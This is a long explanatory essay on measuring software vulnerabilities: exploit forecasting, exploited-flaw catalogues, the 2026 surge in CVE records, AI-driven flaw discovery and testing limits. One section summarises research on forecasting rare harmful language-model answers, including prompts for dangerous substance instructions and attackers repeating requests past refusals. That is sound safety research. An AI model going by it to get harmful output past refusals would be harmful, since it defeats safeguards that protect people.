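Even an accurate base score would describe only what an attacker could do. Attackers ignore most of the flaws rated severe and exploit some that look minor. The security vendor Hive Pro's *Annual Vulnerability Intelligence Report 2025* counts 256 exploited flaws for that year, 32 of them rated medium or low. A company that fixed only high and critical flaws would have left one in eight of these open.

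### Forecasting attacks and estimating past ones

FIRST also runs the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a statistical model that estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. It updates this estimate daily for every published CVE record. FIRST trains the model on attack attempts that security sensors have recorded and on facts about each flaw, such as its vendor, its type and whether working exploit code is public.

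EPSS is easier to test than CVSS because it forecasts whether a flaw will be attacked within the next month. If it gives 1,000 flaws a probability of 1% each, sensors should record attacks on about ten of them in that time. If they record fifty, the forecasts were too low.

But the test covers only attacks that the sensors can detect. The sensors are good at detecting someone who tries the same exploit on thousands of websites. They would almost certainly miss an employee who changes one number in a web address on the company's own payroll page.

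An EPSS score estimates the chance that somebody will attack a flaw anywhere in the world, so a 1% score for the payslip flaw doesn't mean that each customer faces a 1% risk. The risk could be much lower for a small firm, or much higher for one with a disgruntled payroll clerk. Small probabilities also add up. If a company has 300 unrepaired flaws at 1% each, and the forecasts are independent, the chance that somebody somewhere will attack at least one of them is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%.

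Because EPSS looks only at the next month, a flaw that attackers used heavily last year can have a low score today. In May 2025, Peter Mell of NIST and Jonathan Spring of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed a measure for the past, called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV). It combines the old EPSS forecasts for a flaw, one from the start of each 30-day window since the first forecast:

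LEV = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)

Each *p* is the forecast for one window, so each bracket is the chance that the window passed without an attack. Multiplying the brackets gives the chance that every window did. If the last window is incomplete, the formula reduces that window's forecast in proportion. For the payslip flaw, five windows at 1% give 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 4.9%. Ten windows at 8% would give about 57%, even though an attack looked unlikely in any single month.

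Mell and Spring present LEV as a lower bound, but its multiplication treats each month's chance of exploitation as independent of the others. Suppose the model gives 8% a month because its data don't show whether anyone will ever manage to write an exploit. If nobody can, the risk doesn't grow with time, and the 57% that LEV gives after ten months is far too high. LEV also omits attacks before publication, because it starts with the first forecast.

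Adding up the LEV values for many flaws gives the expected number that attackers have exploited so far, without identifying which ones. If 1,000 flaws have a LEV of 4.9% each, the expected number is 49, and a catalogue that lists only ten of them is either incomplete or inconsistent with the forecasts. The accuracy of LEV was unknown when Mell and Spring proposed it, and they said they needed industry's help to measure it.

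### What gets into a catalogue of exploited flaws

CISA adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue when the flaw has a CVE ID, there is reliable evidence of real attacks, and users have a clear way to address it, such as installing a patch. The payslip flaw would have a CVE ID and a clear remedy, but there would be no reliable evidence of attacks, even if the employee had been downloading payslips for a year and a half.

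VulnCheck keeps a broader catalogue than CISA's. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 additions to it in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck itself saw attacks on 61 of these flaws, on vulnerable machines it runs to attract attackers. Only 12 of the 61 were in CISA's catalogue. Two that CISA had not listed were in LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows. Attackers used them to steal credentials, install cryptocurrency miners, and try to spread to other machines. A flaw's absence from CISA's catalogue is therefore weak evidence that nobody is exploiting it.

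Broader catalogues also have gaps, because their contents depend on who is looking for exploitation. Flaws in content management systems, the software behind many websites, account for a third of VulnCheck's additions. Patchstack, a firm that specialises in securing WordPress sites, was the first to report exploitation of 70 flaws, more than anyone else, while CISA was first for 19. Attackers probably concentrate on websites, but firms like Patchstack also make those attacks unusually visible, and nobody does the same for internal payroll systems.

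Inclusion in the catalogue of exploited flaws affects how soon US federal agencies must repair a flaw. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a CISA directive of June 2026 that has agencies set repair deadlines based on whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether an attacker can fully automate the attack, and how much control the attacker gains. In the worst case, an agency has three days to repair the flaw and must also check whether someone has already broken in. For the payslip flaw, the page is on the internet, and an attacker could automate the attack with a short program that requests every payslip number in turn. Both facts come from the system's design, so they don't depend on anyone noticing an attack.

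### Did software become twice as insecure in 2026?

The number of CVE records more than doubled in 2026, so the year is a good test of whether the count measures insecurity. Cornelißen reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 records by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025.

Published counts of records differ. FIRST's total for 2025 was 49,972, about 1,800 more than CVE.ICU's. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gave 93,450 for the year as of 9 November. If both VulnCheck totals were counted the same way, almost 6,800 records appeared in four days, more than five times the year's average pace. A difference in dates or counting rules seems more likely. These gaps are too small to cast doubt on the doubling.

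The rise exceeded FIRST's main forecasts. According to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026), FIRST began the year with a median forecast of about 59,000 CVEs and an upper bound near 118,000. Help Net Security reports that by June FIRST expected about 66,000. The year's total passed 66,000 in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning* (2026). The rise was within FIRST's early range, but anyone who planned staffing around the median had far too few people.

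Most explanations begin with AI tools that search code for flaws. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that these tools account for "a majority of what we're seeing", according to Cornelißen. Help Net Security also points to GitHub and VulnCheck, which had expanded their cataloguing and added records for old flaws. The amount of software is also growing, and some open-source projects are getting their first serious security review.

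Google's Chrome browser is the clearest example of how searching affects flaw counts. Business Standard (2026) reports that Google fixed 433 flaws in one July update, compared with 11 in the equivalent update a year earlier. Google's own staff found 401 of the 433. The count rose 39-fold because Google searched much harder, with better tools, not because Chrome had become that much less secure. Users who installed the update had a safer browser than before.

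Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier. Microsoft disclosed 642 that month, nearly five times as many as in the previous July. A buyer who used these counts to measure insecurity would penalise the vendors for fixing flaws.

The new records include serious, newly reported flaws. Epoch AI (2026) counted only high and critical flaws reported by 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Linux. The highest monthly total before April 2026 was about 490, and the totals for June and July were about 1,550 and 2,500. Backfilled records from cataloguing firms can explain little of this increase. Epoch AI cautions that more people may have become interested in searching for flaws, and that organisations revise severity ratings after publication. Such revisions had already raised its figure for the earlier peak from about 440 to about 490.

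Software may also have become less secure in 2026, since AI agents now write a good deal of code and much of it fails security tests. But the CVE count can't show whether it did, because CVE records don't have to include the date a flaw entered the code. A mistake from last month and one from 2005 each add one to the 2026 total.

### Three accounts of exploitation

The doubling would be much more alarming if attackers were exploiting flaws as fast as researchers were finding them. Published accounts of exploitation in 2026 appear to conflict. Business Standard found no rise in CISA's catalogue by late July, VulnCheck described a stable share of about 1.4%, and Google reported strong growth. Its Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

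Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, sums up Google's finding as growth of "almost 100%". But the averages in the article rose by 71%, from 10.5 exploited flaws a month in 2025 to 18 a month from January to August 2026.

| Account | Period | Figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Standard, on CISA's catalogue | January to late July 2026 | Exploited flaws listed by CISA | No rise |
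| Garrity, on VulnCheck's catalogue | January to June 2026 | 495 exploited flaws, equal to 1.4% of new CVE records | Up 10% on the previous six months |
| Cornelißen, on VulnCheck's catalogue | January to mid-November 2026 | 1,363 exploited flaws, about 1.4% of CVE records | Share described as stable |
| Woollacott, on Google's report | January to August 2026 | 18 exploited flaws a month | Up 71% on the 2025 average |

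Much of the conflict comes from the denominator. VulnCheck divides the number of exploited flaws by the number of CVE records that year, so if the records double and the percentage stays the same, the number of exploited flaws has doubled too. VulnCheck counted 884 exploited flaws in 2025, according to an article reposted by longform.social (2026). The 1,363 by mid-November 2026 are 54% more, but exploited flaws fell from about 1.8% to about 1.4% of all CVE records, so a report that exploitation rose and a report that it fell could both be accurate.

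Help Net Security makes this mistake in describing FIRST's June forecast. The article states that the share of flaws needing urgent action has held steady and that the burden of patching them stays flat, but these can't both be true while the total number of flaws is rising.

Garrity calculates the 1.4% by dividing all the flaws that entered the catalogue in a period, including old ones, by the CVE records published in that period, so it is also not the share of 2026's flaws that attackers have exploited. The ratio was 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026), and 2.7% in late 2023, so "stable" describes only the months since January 2026.

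The trend also depends on the period measured. If VulnCheck counted the same way throughout, it added about 83 exploited flaws a month up to June and about 190 a month after that. Anyone who looked in July would have missed most of the increase. VulnCheck counted about 200 flaws exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, close to Garrity's figures of 194 and 196 for the two previous years. He warns that evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after publication, so the figures for recent flaws will probably grow.

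Definitions differ even more. Google's average for 2025 works out to 126 exploited flaws for the year, while VulnCheck counted 884 and Hive Pro 256. Rapid7 (2026), another security vendor, counted 146, but included only newly disclosed flaws with a CVSS score of at least 7. That was about double the 71 it counted the year before, and the increase came well before the surge in CVE records.

Google counts zero-days separately. Woollacott reports that the average rose from eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in the first eight months of 2026. However, Google Threat Intelligence Group acknowledged in an earlier review that its data may not include all zero-day attacks.

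The figures suggest that attackers exploited more flaws in 2026 than in 2025, but exploitation grew more slowly than the number of published flaws. CISA's catalogue shows no rise, but this is weak evidence against one because the list is narrow and the comparison stopped in July. Better detection may explain some of the increase in the other sources. For a team installing patches, the number of exploited flaws matters more than the percentage of published flaws that are exploited, because each exploited flaw takes time to fix.

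### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Even before flaws enter a CVE count, their number depends on the stage at which they are counted. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed figures for these stages. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives software makers and other partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and reports the results to their maintainers. Its public dashboard covers only this open-source work, so it omits what partners find in their own products, such as Mozilla's 271 fixes in one version of Firefox.

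Openwall (2026) reproduces the dashboard's totals for 22 May. The table compares them with the totals Anthropic published on 2 November. Percentages are shares of all candidates.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 (6.9%) | 5,087 (13.4%) |
| Patched | 97 (0.4%) | 629 (1.7%) |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked whether it is a vulnerability. Most candidates are still waiting for review, so the steep drop from candidates to patches doesn't mean that the rest were false alarms. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about 17% of the total, and judged 6,009 of them to be real.

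That is a success rate of 94.2%, but it can't be applied to all 37,966, because Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look severe and the reviewed candidates are therefore not a random sample. The rate also counts flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Reviewers also lowered some of the model's severity ratings. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had checked 1,752 candidates that the model rated high or critical. They found 1,587 to be real, but confirmed only 1,094 as high or critical.

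Some flaws are reported to maintainers before anyone has checked them. Of the 1,596 reported by May, 1,129 had gone unchecked at the maintainers' request. By November, unchecked reports made up 3,225 of the 5,087. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess. One project isn't enough to establish an error rate for the rest, but its results are a reason not to assume that the 94.2% from paid reviewers holds for unchecked reports.

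VulnCheck and Anthropic also disagree about how many flaws maintainers have fixed. VulnCheck counts 217, and calls the result "a staggering failure". *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that 217 is the number marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings, while the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a patch. Between early September and November, the ledger's total rose by 15, while the dashboard's rose by 208. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model, so each has a commercial interest in how readers see the numbers.

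Totals can also go down. Three of Anthropic's totals, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers, were lower in November than in October because Anthropic had found that many reports described the same flaws and had stopped counting the duplicates. A buyer comparing the two months might have mistaken this correction for a setback in the search.

VulnCheck could attribute 442 of the CVE records published by 9 November to Anthropic, about 0.5%. Attackers had exploited two of these flaws, including the one in Ghost, and VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger has been exaggerated. But the project is meant to get flaws fixed before attackers use them, so the low number could also mean that it is working. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many of the 442 flaws attackers would have found on their own.

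## Why flaws surface after release

A vendor can test a program for months and still release it with a serious flaw, because customers soon use it far more than the testers did. Suppose that a company's document system confuses two users about once in every million requests and opens a file for the wrong person. If the vendor runs 10,000 random tests, the chance that none of them triggers the flaw is:

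(1 − 0.000001)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.99

The vendor will almost certainly release the system without having seen the flaw. The company's 5,000 employees then each make 40 requests a day. Over a year of 250 working days, they make 50 million requests, and the system opens the wrong file about 50 times. The vendor would have needed about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once.

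Heavy use reveals only flaws that ordinary use can trigger, and the payslip flaw in the hypothetical payroll program was not one of them. Someone has to look for a flaw like that, and several things can prompt them to do so after release.

### What a clean test result shows

Testers often finish without seeing a single failure, and a short calculation shows how much confidence that deserves. If each use fails with probability *p*, then *n* independent tests all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the one for which:

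(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has had no deaths in 100 operations may still have an underlying death rate of up to 3%.

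By this rule, 10,000 clean tests of the document system put its failure rate below 3 in 10,000. At 50 million requests a year, that would still allow up to 15,000 wrongly opened files.

The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of later use, but they are not a random sample of an attacker's requests. If the document system confuses two users only when their requests arrive within a thousandth of a second of each other, employees will rarely trigger the error by accident. But an attacker who discovers the pattern can send requests timed to match it all day, and perhaps one in ten will succeed. The 3/*n* limit would still hold for the employees' requests, but not for the attacker's.

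### Why very rare failures defeat testing

Engineers who build aircraft controls need to show that failures are extremely rare. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how much testing this would take. If a system is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights, its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testers running one copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

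Even with repairs along the way, testing would take too long to bring a program up to the aircraft standard. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that standard. At ten inputs a second, the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

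The difficulty depends on how often the system receives inputs. If it receives one a month, and testers can run and check ten a second, the same calculation gives 16 days instead of 1.14 million years. Few busy systems can be tested so much faster than they run in normal use.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered what an observer can conclude from a long run without failure in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. For an observer who starts with no other information, a program that has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing has this chance of surviving another *t* hours:

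*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, there is a 50% chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing, and a 10% chance that it will run for another 9,000. Claiming much higher reliability requires strong evidence from elsewhere, such as the record of similar products, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

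They also found that testing yields less and less as it continues. In data from a military-style command and control system, testers needed nearly twelve times as much running time to reach the 130th failure as to reach the 40th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures tend to appear early. The rest are harder to find, and removing them makes less difference.

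Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found that their main message still held. Faster and cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to the test equipment and to whatever decides which answers are correct. The second matters a great deal for security, because a checking program that looked only for a payslip would have passed the faulty page every time. Littlewood and Strigini also said that others had misread their earlier work as setting one fixed numerical limit on what anyone can establish about software, and they rejected that idea.

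A mathematical model explains why progress is so slow. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) start with a single bug that affects a share *E* of uses. Its chance of surviving *t* random tests is about e<sup>−*Et*</sup>, which falls very quickly as testing goes on. But a large program has many bugs, some of them thousands of times more common than others. After *t* tests, most of the bugs that affect many more than one use in *t* have gone, and those that affect far fewer cause little trouble. The failures that remain come mainly from bugs in between, and Brady and colleagues show that the overall failure rate is roughly:

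*k* / *t*

The constant *k* depends on how good the program was to begin with and how broadly the testers covered it. If *k* is 5, a program fails about once in 2,000 uses after 10,000 tests, and ten times as much testing only reduces this to once in 20,000. Earlier measurements on IBM's mainframe operating systems followed the same pattern.

The model assumes that programmers correct every bug they find, so real programs may do worse than it predicts. It also implies that testing removes the smallest number of bugs consistent with the tests the program has passed. Bugs outside the tested area remain until someone uses the program differently. Brady and colleagues report from their own work in software development that a new tester often finds important bugs quickly, even after another team has reached the point of diminishing returns. Customers also act as new testers, because they use the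 program in ways the vendor's team didn't.

### Forecasting a language model's rare answers

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. A request that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will probably look safe in a single test, but repeated trials can show how often the model complies.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures too rare to appear in a small test. They define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a given unwanted behaviour. They measure this probability for each test request, then estimate the highest one among many more requests.

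An invented example shows the pattern they rely on. Suppose the top 1% of requests in a test of 1,000 have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in 10<sup>8</sup>, and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 10<sup>4</sup>. The exponent halves, from 8 to 4, as the requests become ten times rarer. If it keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 requests should elicit a failure about once in 100 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in ten. A developer could therefore expect a serious failure in deployment without having seen one in testing.

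Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, suggests that the highest scores will lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

To test this, they had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than generating and judging thousands of full answers.

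The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 requests to 90,000. Yet the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors were small in absolute terms, but they would matter to a developer expecting billions of requests.

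The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. This improvement is useful because an underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. In a smaller, more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues generated full answers and searched them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

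Even if no single request is very dangerous, the total risk can be high. If 100,000 requests each have a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 86%. An attacker can exploit this by repeating a request.

The forecasts assume that users will send the deployed model the same kinds of request as the testers did. Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who change their wording in response to refusals, nor did they extrapolate by more than a factor of 1,000. Forecasting from a thousand test requests to a day's use of a service that handles billions would mean extrapolating by a factor of at least a million. The method is therefore better at predicting the effects of ordinary growth in use than those of a determined attacker.

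### A quiet period after release

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found that security flaws tend to surface in a different pattern from ordinary bugs. Software engineers have often seen the easiest bugs appear soon after release and the rest more slowly, as one might expect if flaws surfaced only because people used a program more. The study matched the release dates of 700 versions of 38 popular programs, including operating systems, browsers and servers, to flaws published between January 1999 and January 2008. It included only flaws for which somebody had demonstrated a practical exploit.

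For each version, they compared the time from release to the first published flaw with the time from the first flaw to the second. The first wait was longer in 431 of the 700 versions (62%), a pattern they call the honeymoon effect. The median time to the first flaw was 110 days. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54 overall and 1.8 for major releases.

The first wait would be longer in about half of the versions if people found flaws at a constant average rate, and in fewer than half if they found the easy flaws first. The 62% figure is a modest majority, but engineers had expected fewer than half.

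Clark and colleagues attribute the quiet period mainly to unfamiliarity. Attackers have to learn how a program works before they can break it, and what they learn from one flaw helps them find the next. Clark and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Jonsson, in which students found bugs rapidly once they had taken the time to learn the system.

Their best evidence comes from reused code. New versions usually keep much of the old program, and 77% of the first flaws found in them also affected at least one earlier version. People could have found those flaws before the new version came out, but nobody had reported them. The honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high when the first flaw was new to that version as when it came from older code. This suggests that attackers' knowledge of the old code shortens a new release's honeymoon.

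Flaw counts are also harder to compare fairly when programs differ in age. People found 66 flaws in Windows Vista during its first year and 119 in Windows XP over the same 12 months, and Microsoft credited its secure-development process with the 45% reduction. But XP was already six years old, and people had found only 28 flaws in it during its own first year.

The size of the honeymoon effect is open to doubt. Some new versions came out with flaws that were already public, so they had no honeymoon. When Clark and colleagues included these versions, the median wait fell to 83 days and the median ratio to 1.0, so the typical version had no honeymoon effect. Their ratios are also hard to reconcile. The medians for open-source and closed-source programs were 1.23 and 1.48, both lower than the overall 1.54, although nearly every version belonged to one group or the other. The 700 versions are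 also not independent cases, since one old flaw can affect several versions of the same program.

The same pattern could have other causes. Clark and colleagues suggest that the first published flaw may attract attackers by showing that the program is weak. A new version may also have too few users at first to be worth attacking. Vendors often publish several flaws together, which would make the second wait short even if different people found them months apart. The publication dates aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

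In *Moving Targets*, a later study, Clark, Collis and colleagues (2014) avoided some of the differences between programs by comparing two kinds of release of the same browser, Firefox. The frequent releases brought new code to users sooner than the slower, extended-support releases, but did not have higher rates of reported flaws. They concluded that attackers needed time to exploit the unfamiliar code. This fits the explanation based on learning, but the evidence comes from one browser, and from a time when people did most of the learning themselves.

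### When the surroundings change

A program can also become less secure without any change to its code. Suppose the document system opens the wrong file for 1% of requests from phones and never for requests from computers. When the vendor tested it, one request in 10,000 came from a phone, so the overall failure rate was one in a million. The company then gives everyone a phone app, and soon a tenth of all requests come from phones. The failure rate rises to one in 1,000, and the number of wrongly opened files rises from 50 a year to 50,000.

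Littlewood and Strigini warn that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment. In 1993 they knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. A vendor with thousands of customers therefore can't give them all the same figure, even if they all run the same version.

Connecting a system to a new network can matter more than changes in how people use it. A payroll reports page may reasonably have no password if it is on a network that only two computers in a locked office can reach. If a technician later connects that network to the internet so that managers can work from home, anyone who finds the address can read the reports. The vendor's original tests were accurate, but they were done when strangers couldn't reach the page.

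The same kind of change can make an existing flaw worse. If a company that used the payroll program gave logins to 3,000 contractors, the payslip flaw would let each of them download every employee's payslip. The number of possible attackers would grow from a few to thousands, so someone would be more likely to notice the flaw.

### When searching becomes worthwhile

Deliberate searches for flaws take time and money, so attackers must choose which programs are worth searching. Suppose finding a flaw in a payroll program costs an attacker $20,000, and exploiting it brings in $2 for each employee whose details it exposes. The attacker would lose $18,000 if the system held the details of 1,000 employees, but would make $180,000 if it held those of 100,000. The program's flaws are therefore much more likely to surface once it becomes popular, even if it is no more flawed than before.

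*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) interprets the honeymoon effect in terms of popularity: the more popular a program is, the sooner after release its first flaw is published. Popularity is hard to separate from familiarity, because more people know how a widely used program works. The difference between new and reused code gives familiarity some independent support, since both kinds of code in a new version have the same users. But both explanations could be true, because having many users to target gives attackers a reason to become familiar with a program.

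New search tools can lower the cost of finding flaws. If a tool reduced the cost of finding the payroll flaw from $20,000 to $1,000, even the system with 1,000 employees would be worth attacking. A tool can also reveal many old flaws at once, as happened when Google fixed 433 flaws in one Chrome update in 2026. Neither the age of the code nor years without a reported flaw would have given users much warning.

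Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first, but fixing a flaw also reveals it to attackers. They can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what the vendor changed, and attack customers who haven't installed the patch. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, cites earlier research showing that disclosure and patches lead to earlier attacks and, in the short run, more frequent ones.

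The balance may differ between products. Among exploited flaws at the firms in Project Glasswing, more than half already had public evidence of exploitation when they were published, and the median delay between publication and the first such evidence was zero days. In a comparison group, a quarter had such evidence by publication, and the median delay was 175 days. Finding flaws sooner is especially valuable where attackers usually exploit them before publication. Where attacks mostly come later, users have more time to install patches, but publication is also more likely to have helped the attackers. The dates alone don't show how many attackers learned of a flaw from its publication.

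### Unseen flaws and newly created ones

When a flaw surfaces after release, it may have been in the program all along, or somebody may have created it since. The payroll program could have had any of these histories:

| Origin of the flaw | Example | Could tests before the original release have found it? | Would undoing the latest change remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present and unseen | The original release lets employees download each other's payslips | Yes, if testers had requested somebody else's payslip | No |
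| Created by a change to the code | A later update removes a check that used to work | No | Yes, by going back to the previous version |
| Created by a change in the surroundings | A technician connects an unprotected reports page to the internet | Only if testers had considered that connection | Yes, by disconnecting the page |

Investigators can often tell these cases apart by trying the exploit on older versions and in the original environment. Clark and colleagues had too many flaws to test this way, so they compared each flaw's publication date with the list of versions it affected. If a flaw affected versions 8 and 7 but not version 6, they concluded that version 7 introduced it. The method depends on accurate lists, and they had to check and correct more than 3,000 entries by hand.

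Repairs can also create flaws. Littlewood and Strigini note that many reliability models assume every fix works, although a bad fix can make a program less reliable. They saw no way to regain confidence from operation alone except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

Some customers put off new versions for this reason, but the figures from Clark and colleagues suggest that waiting offers limited protection. Only 23% of the first flaws found in new versions were new to those versions. A customer who stayed on the previous version would have avoided those flaws but would still have had most of the others.

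## How long flaws stay hidden, and how long they stay open

Some flaws last for weeks and others for decades. A flaw's lifetime runs from its introduction to its fix and is the same for everyone who uses the product. Its exposure window is the time during which an attacker could exploit it in an installed system. This window varies between customers because they install the fix on different dates.

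In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues measure both periods from the day the vendor releases the first version with the flaw, because outsiders have nothing to examine before then. For the payslip flaw in the invented payroll program, this makes the lifetime 59 days shorter than counting from the developer's mistake. The table assumes that the slow customer installed version 6.0 on the day it came out.

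| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, counted from the mistake | 4 March 2023 | 14 April 2026 | 1,137 days |
| Lifetime, counted from the release | 2 May 2023 | 14 April 2026 | 1,078 days |
| Exposure window of the slow customer | 2 May 2023 | 9 September 2026 | 1,226 days |
| Part of that window after the fix | 14 April 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 148 days |
| Part of that window after publication | 30 April 2026 | 9 September 2026 | 132 days |

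Vendors and public databases usually record when a fix came out and when the flaw became public. Only the customer knows when the fix was installed. Researchers usually have to use the program's history to work out when the flaw was introduced.

### Tracing a flaw to its origin

Programmers keep their code in a version-control system, which stores every change (a "commit") with its date. To date a flaw, a researcher finds the commit that fixed it, notes which old lines the fix changed or deleted, and looks up the commit that last altered each of those lines. The first release that includes that commit counts as the flaw's starting point.

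This works well if one faulty line caused the flaw. But the payslip fix only adds a missing check, so there is no old line to look up. A researcher could look up the neighbouring lines instead, but this gives the right date only if somebody wrote them when the mistake was made. Cosmetic edits cause errors too. If a programmer splits a long line in two, the system gives both halves a new date, and a ten-year-old flaw looks recent.

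Many fixes also alter lines of different ages. Shi and colleagues describe one such fix in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system. In November 2017, its developers fixed a flaw by deleting a 64-line function. Of these lines, 63 dated from August 2017 and one from a version about eight years older, so the flaw had lasted either less than four months or more than eight years. Shi and colleagues dated every flaw twice, by its newest altered line and by its oldest. The two methods gave the same release for only 38% of the OpenBSD flaws and 44% of the Firefox flaws.

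Keller, Meyers and Meneely (2023), in *What Happens When We Fuzz?*, studied bugs found by OSS-Fuzz, a Google system that runs open-source programs on automatically generated inputs until something goes wrong. Of 44,102 reports, they could trace only 8,114 (18%) to an origin with full details. The median bug had been in the code for 324 days when OSS-Fuzz detected it, but the median time from detection to fix was two days. Only 21% of the bugs concerned security.

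An earlier study of OSS-Fuzz used the system's own records and found a median time to detection of five days. The two samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from when each study starts counting, since those records don't cover the time a bug existed before OSS-Fuzz began testing the code.

### Why young code looks better than it is

A flaw's lifetime is known only after somebody finds the flaw. A flaw still hidden in three-year-old code will have a lifetime of more than three years, but nobody can say how much more. Statisticians call such data right-censored.

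Censoring makes new code look safer than it is. Suppose two versions of a program each contain 100 flaws, and people find the flaws in both at the same rate, after four years on average. One version came out ten years ago and the other two years ago. People will have found about 92 flaws in the older version, with an average lifetime of 3.1 years, and 39 in the newer one, with an average of 11 months. The newer version seems to have less than half as many flaws, and people seem to find them more than three times as fast.

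Medical researchers face a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, but they can correct for it because they know how many such patients there are. Nobody knows how many flaws a program still hides, so the same correction isn't possible. A partial remedy is to compare versions at the same age, for instance by counting only the flaws found in each version's first four years. This excludes the newest versions, which are usually the ones a buyer wants to know about.

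### Twenty-two years of OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter asked whether software gets safer as it ages. They collected the flaws reported in OpenBSD over seven and a half years from May 1998, which covered 15 versions, and read through old code by hand to find when each flaw was introduced. Of the 140 flaws, 87 (62%) were already in the first version they studied. At least 61% of the lines in the final version also dated from that first version, so the old code wasn't necessarily worse than the new.

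It took 2.6 years to find half of those 87 flaws. Ozment and Schechter call this a lower bound on the median lifetime, because other original flaws might still have been hidden. They also measured lifetimes from May 1998, even for flaws that were older.

Reports of the original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. The drop is too large to be due to chance, but vulnerability reports don't record how many people were searching or for how long. Reports would also have fallen if people had lost interest in the old code.

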